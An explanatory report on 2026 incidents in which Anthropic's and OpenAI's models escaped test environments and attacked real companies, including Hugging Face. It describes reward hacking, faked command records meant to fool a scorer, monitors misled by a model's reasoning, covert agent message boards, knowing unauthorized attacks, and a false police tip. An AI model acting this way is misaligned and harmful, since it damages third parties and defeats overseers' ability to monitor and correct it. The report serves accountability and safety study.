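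Anthropic also ran the missed check, by giving the transcripts to monitors that had not been running at the time. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught all the behavior. An older kind, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had misled the monitor, much as it had misled Anthropic in July.

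### How often newer models do it

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran several models through them to see whether newer models had the same faults. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
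| Attempt to get out of the test environment during other coding work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows a clear improvement, but about a third is still a high rate for an action such as breaking into a third party's system. It is hard to say what these rates mean for real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and whenever the newer models did serious harm, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was fake. A model that correctly recognizes a simulation has done nothing dangerous by attacking it, but the real incidents show that models can't reliably tell simulations from real systems.

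### The version that employees preferred

Anthropic searched its training for the cause of the biased reasoning but did not find a single one. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined. For example, a model decided that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. These rates did not rise during training, so training doesn't seem to have directly rewarded such reasoning.

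The search did uncover a decision to train Mythos 5 without a few exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. Anthropic had early versions of these exercises at the time. In one kind, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only if it accepts that. Anthropic had weak evidence that such exercises made the model lazy, so it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within normal variation. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as the final model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and no longer thinks they were particularly to blame for the laziness.

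Here Anthropic described a release decision, the reasons for it, and its incentive to give users a model they would like. The July report mentioned none of this. Anthropic knew in July how it had trained Mythos 5, but it was treating the incidents as a fault in the test and may not have connected them to that training.

Anthropic also has some evidence that its decision to leave out boundary exercises mattered. It resumed training from a mid-training version of Mythos 5, using a broader set of boundary exercises. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the version trained with the broader set. But those exercises were more varied than the ones Anthropic had left out, so the result doesn't show how the rejected version would have behaved.

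The open connection still mattered. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. That must be true of the harm, since a model in a sealed environment can't reach a real company. The harm also would not have happened without the model's faults, but those need a different remedy, because isolation doesn't help when a model has internet access for legitimate reasons, as in the British test.

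Some coverage kept to a simpler explanation, close to the one Anthropic had just withdrawn. After the September assessment, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still said that the environment had accidentally given the model false information "and the model believed it".

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's incident was larger and involved many models working together. In July, the company said its models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported. It published a fuller explanation on August 26 in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published the results of an outside investigation.

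The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to attack the program through that flaw. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left one another messages on a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 10 and July 13. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used this message board and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

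OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task), persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also cites missing safeguards. Neither the protections on its public products nor its monitoring of models' reasoning was running during these tests.

According to both accounts, some tasks were impossible to complete without cheating. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way.

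The accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. But the agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also mentions this motive, under persistence.

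The remedy depends on whether agents want answers or want to deceive a scorer. If they want answers, a developer can block access to them. Agents that want to deceive a scorer also have a reason to falsify the records that investigators later rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the record of a command or its result in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small trials, and when agents explained the faking in their reasoning, their aim was to trick the scorer, not a person.

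OpenAI's agents also lacked the excuse Anthropic had first offered for Claude. Their instructions restricted them to the intended flaw, and many of them recognized that they were attacking a real company. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", then discussed its goal. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part in it. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from releasing private data.

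### Evidence for reward hacking as the cause

OpenAI traced the cheating to training. It found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. The increase alone doesn't show that the behavior caused the July attack. Testing whether the attack would have happened without it would have required retraining the model.

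Anthropic came closer to testing OpenAI's explanation by adding the suspected cause to a different model. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 faulty exercises in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, then tested this version in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. The result is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation but not proof, because Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the faulty exercises, made the hacking easy, and simulated the whole internet.

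OpenAI tested the effect of the missing safeguards by measuring how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, so the absence of the usual safeguards probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI had a defensible reason for leaving them off, because it wanted to measure what the models could do, but this made it more important to isolate the test.

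### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

The technical report attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". "Unexpected" is hard to accept, because the report's own chronology shows that OpenAI's staff had come across parts of the problem several times.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
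| June 27 | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that someone had broken into Hugging Face | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
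| July 19–20 | Another alert led staff to the agents and then to Hugging Face's stolen credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents had a new message board running by July 8, a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these dates, which are the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. That can be true even though responders had identified the board on June 27, if nobody told the leaders. But OpenAI doesn't explain why nobody told them, or why the on-call staff thought it was safe to let the test continue.

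Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes almost no reasoning by models or employees. The summary quotes the models at length, but the complaint about employees is fair, because their reasons would help other companies and be of little use to an attacker. Mowshowitz also writes that a team saw the message board in late May and decided not to interfere. OpenAI's account supports something like this for June 27, but for May it shows only that a team observed the activity, so the decision is his inference.

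The delay after the missed warning left the agents running, and it may also be part of the reason the model was susceptible. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model while the unauthorized message board and internet access existed, and that the more serious kinds of sharing between agents became more common as training went on. If somebody had stopped the training in May and closed off the board, the model might not have learned to look for one.

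OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after improving the monitors to recognize this specific behavior. More importantly, an alert reached staff on June 27, and they let the test continue. OpenAI addresses this more directly in its new rules, under which responders to the most severe alerts are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

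### What the outside investigators could examine

Outsiders had far better access in this case than with Tay, Bing Chat or the flattering version of GPT-4o. Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days, analyzed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers.

But OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, so the investigation can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of what staff knew in May. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and the scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The finding that it did is well supported, but a report that examines the benchmark and leaves out the training will make the benchmark look more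 important.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They had too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

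### Reporting after the summer

METR used the Hugging Face incident to argue that AI companies should log all cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and open the most serious ones to independent investigation of the causes, according to The Decoder. The agreement Anthropic announced with METR in September is broader than OpenAI's. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

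The legal duties are narrower. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. A loss of control over a model qualifies only if someone is killed or injured, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

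In an August 10 letter to Anthropic, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized environment, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected party or the public. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, Casar's office called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that it had not addressed this question.

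Anthropic has since begun to publish less serious cases too. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Some of the other websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the summer's incidents and said they had minimal effect. It withheld the organizations' names and some details because the organizations had asked it to and because publishing them could expose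 weaknesses in their systems.
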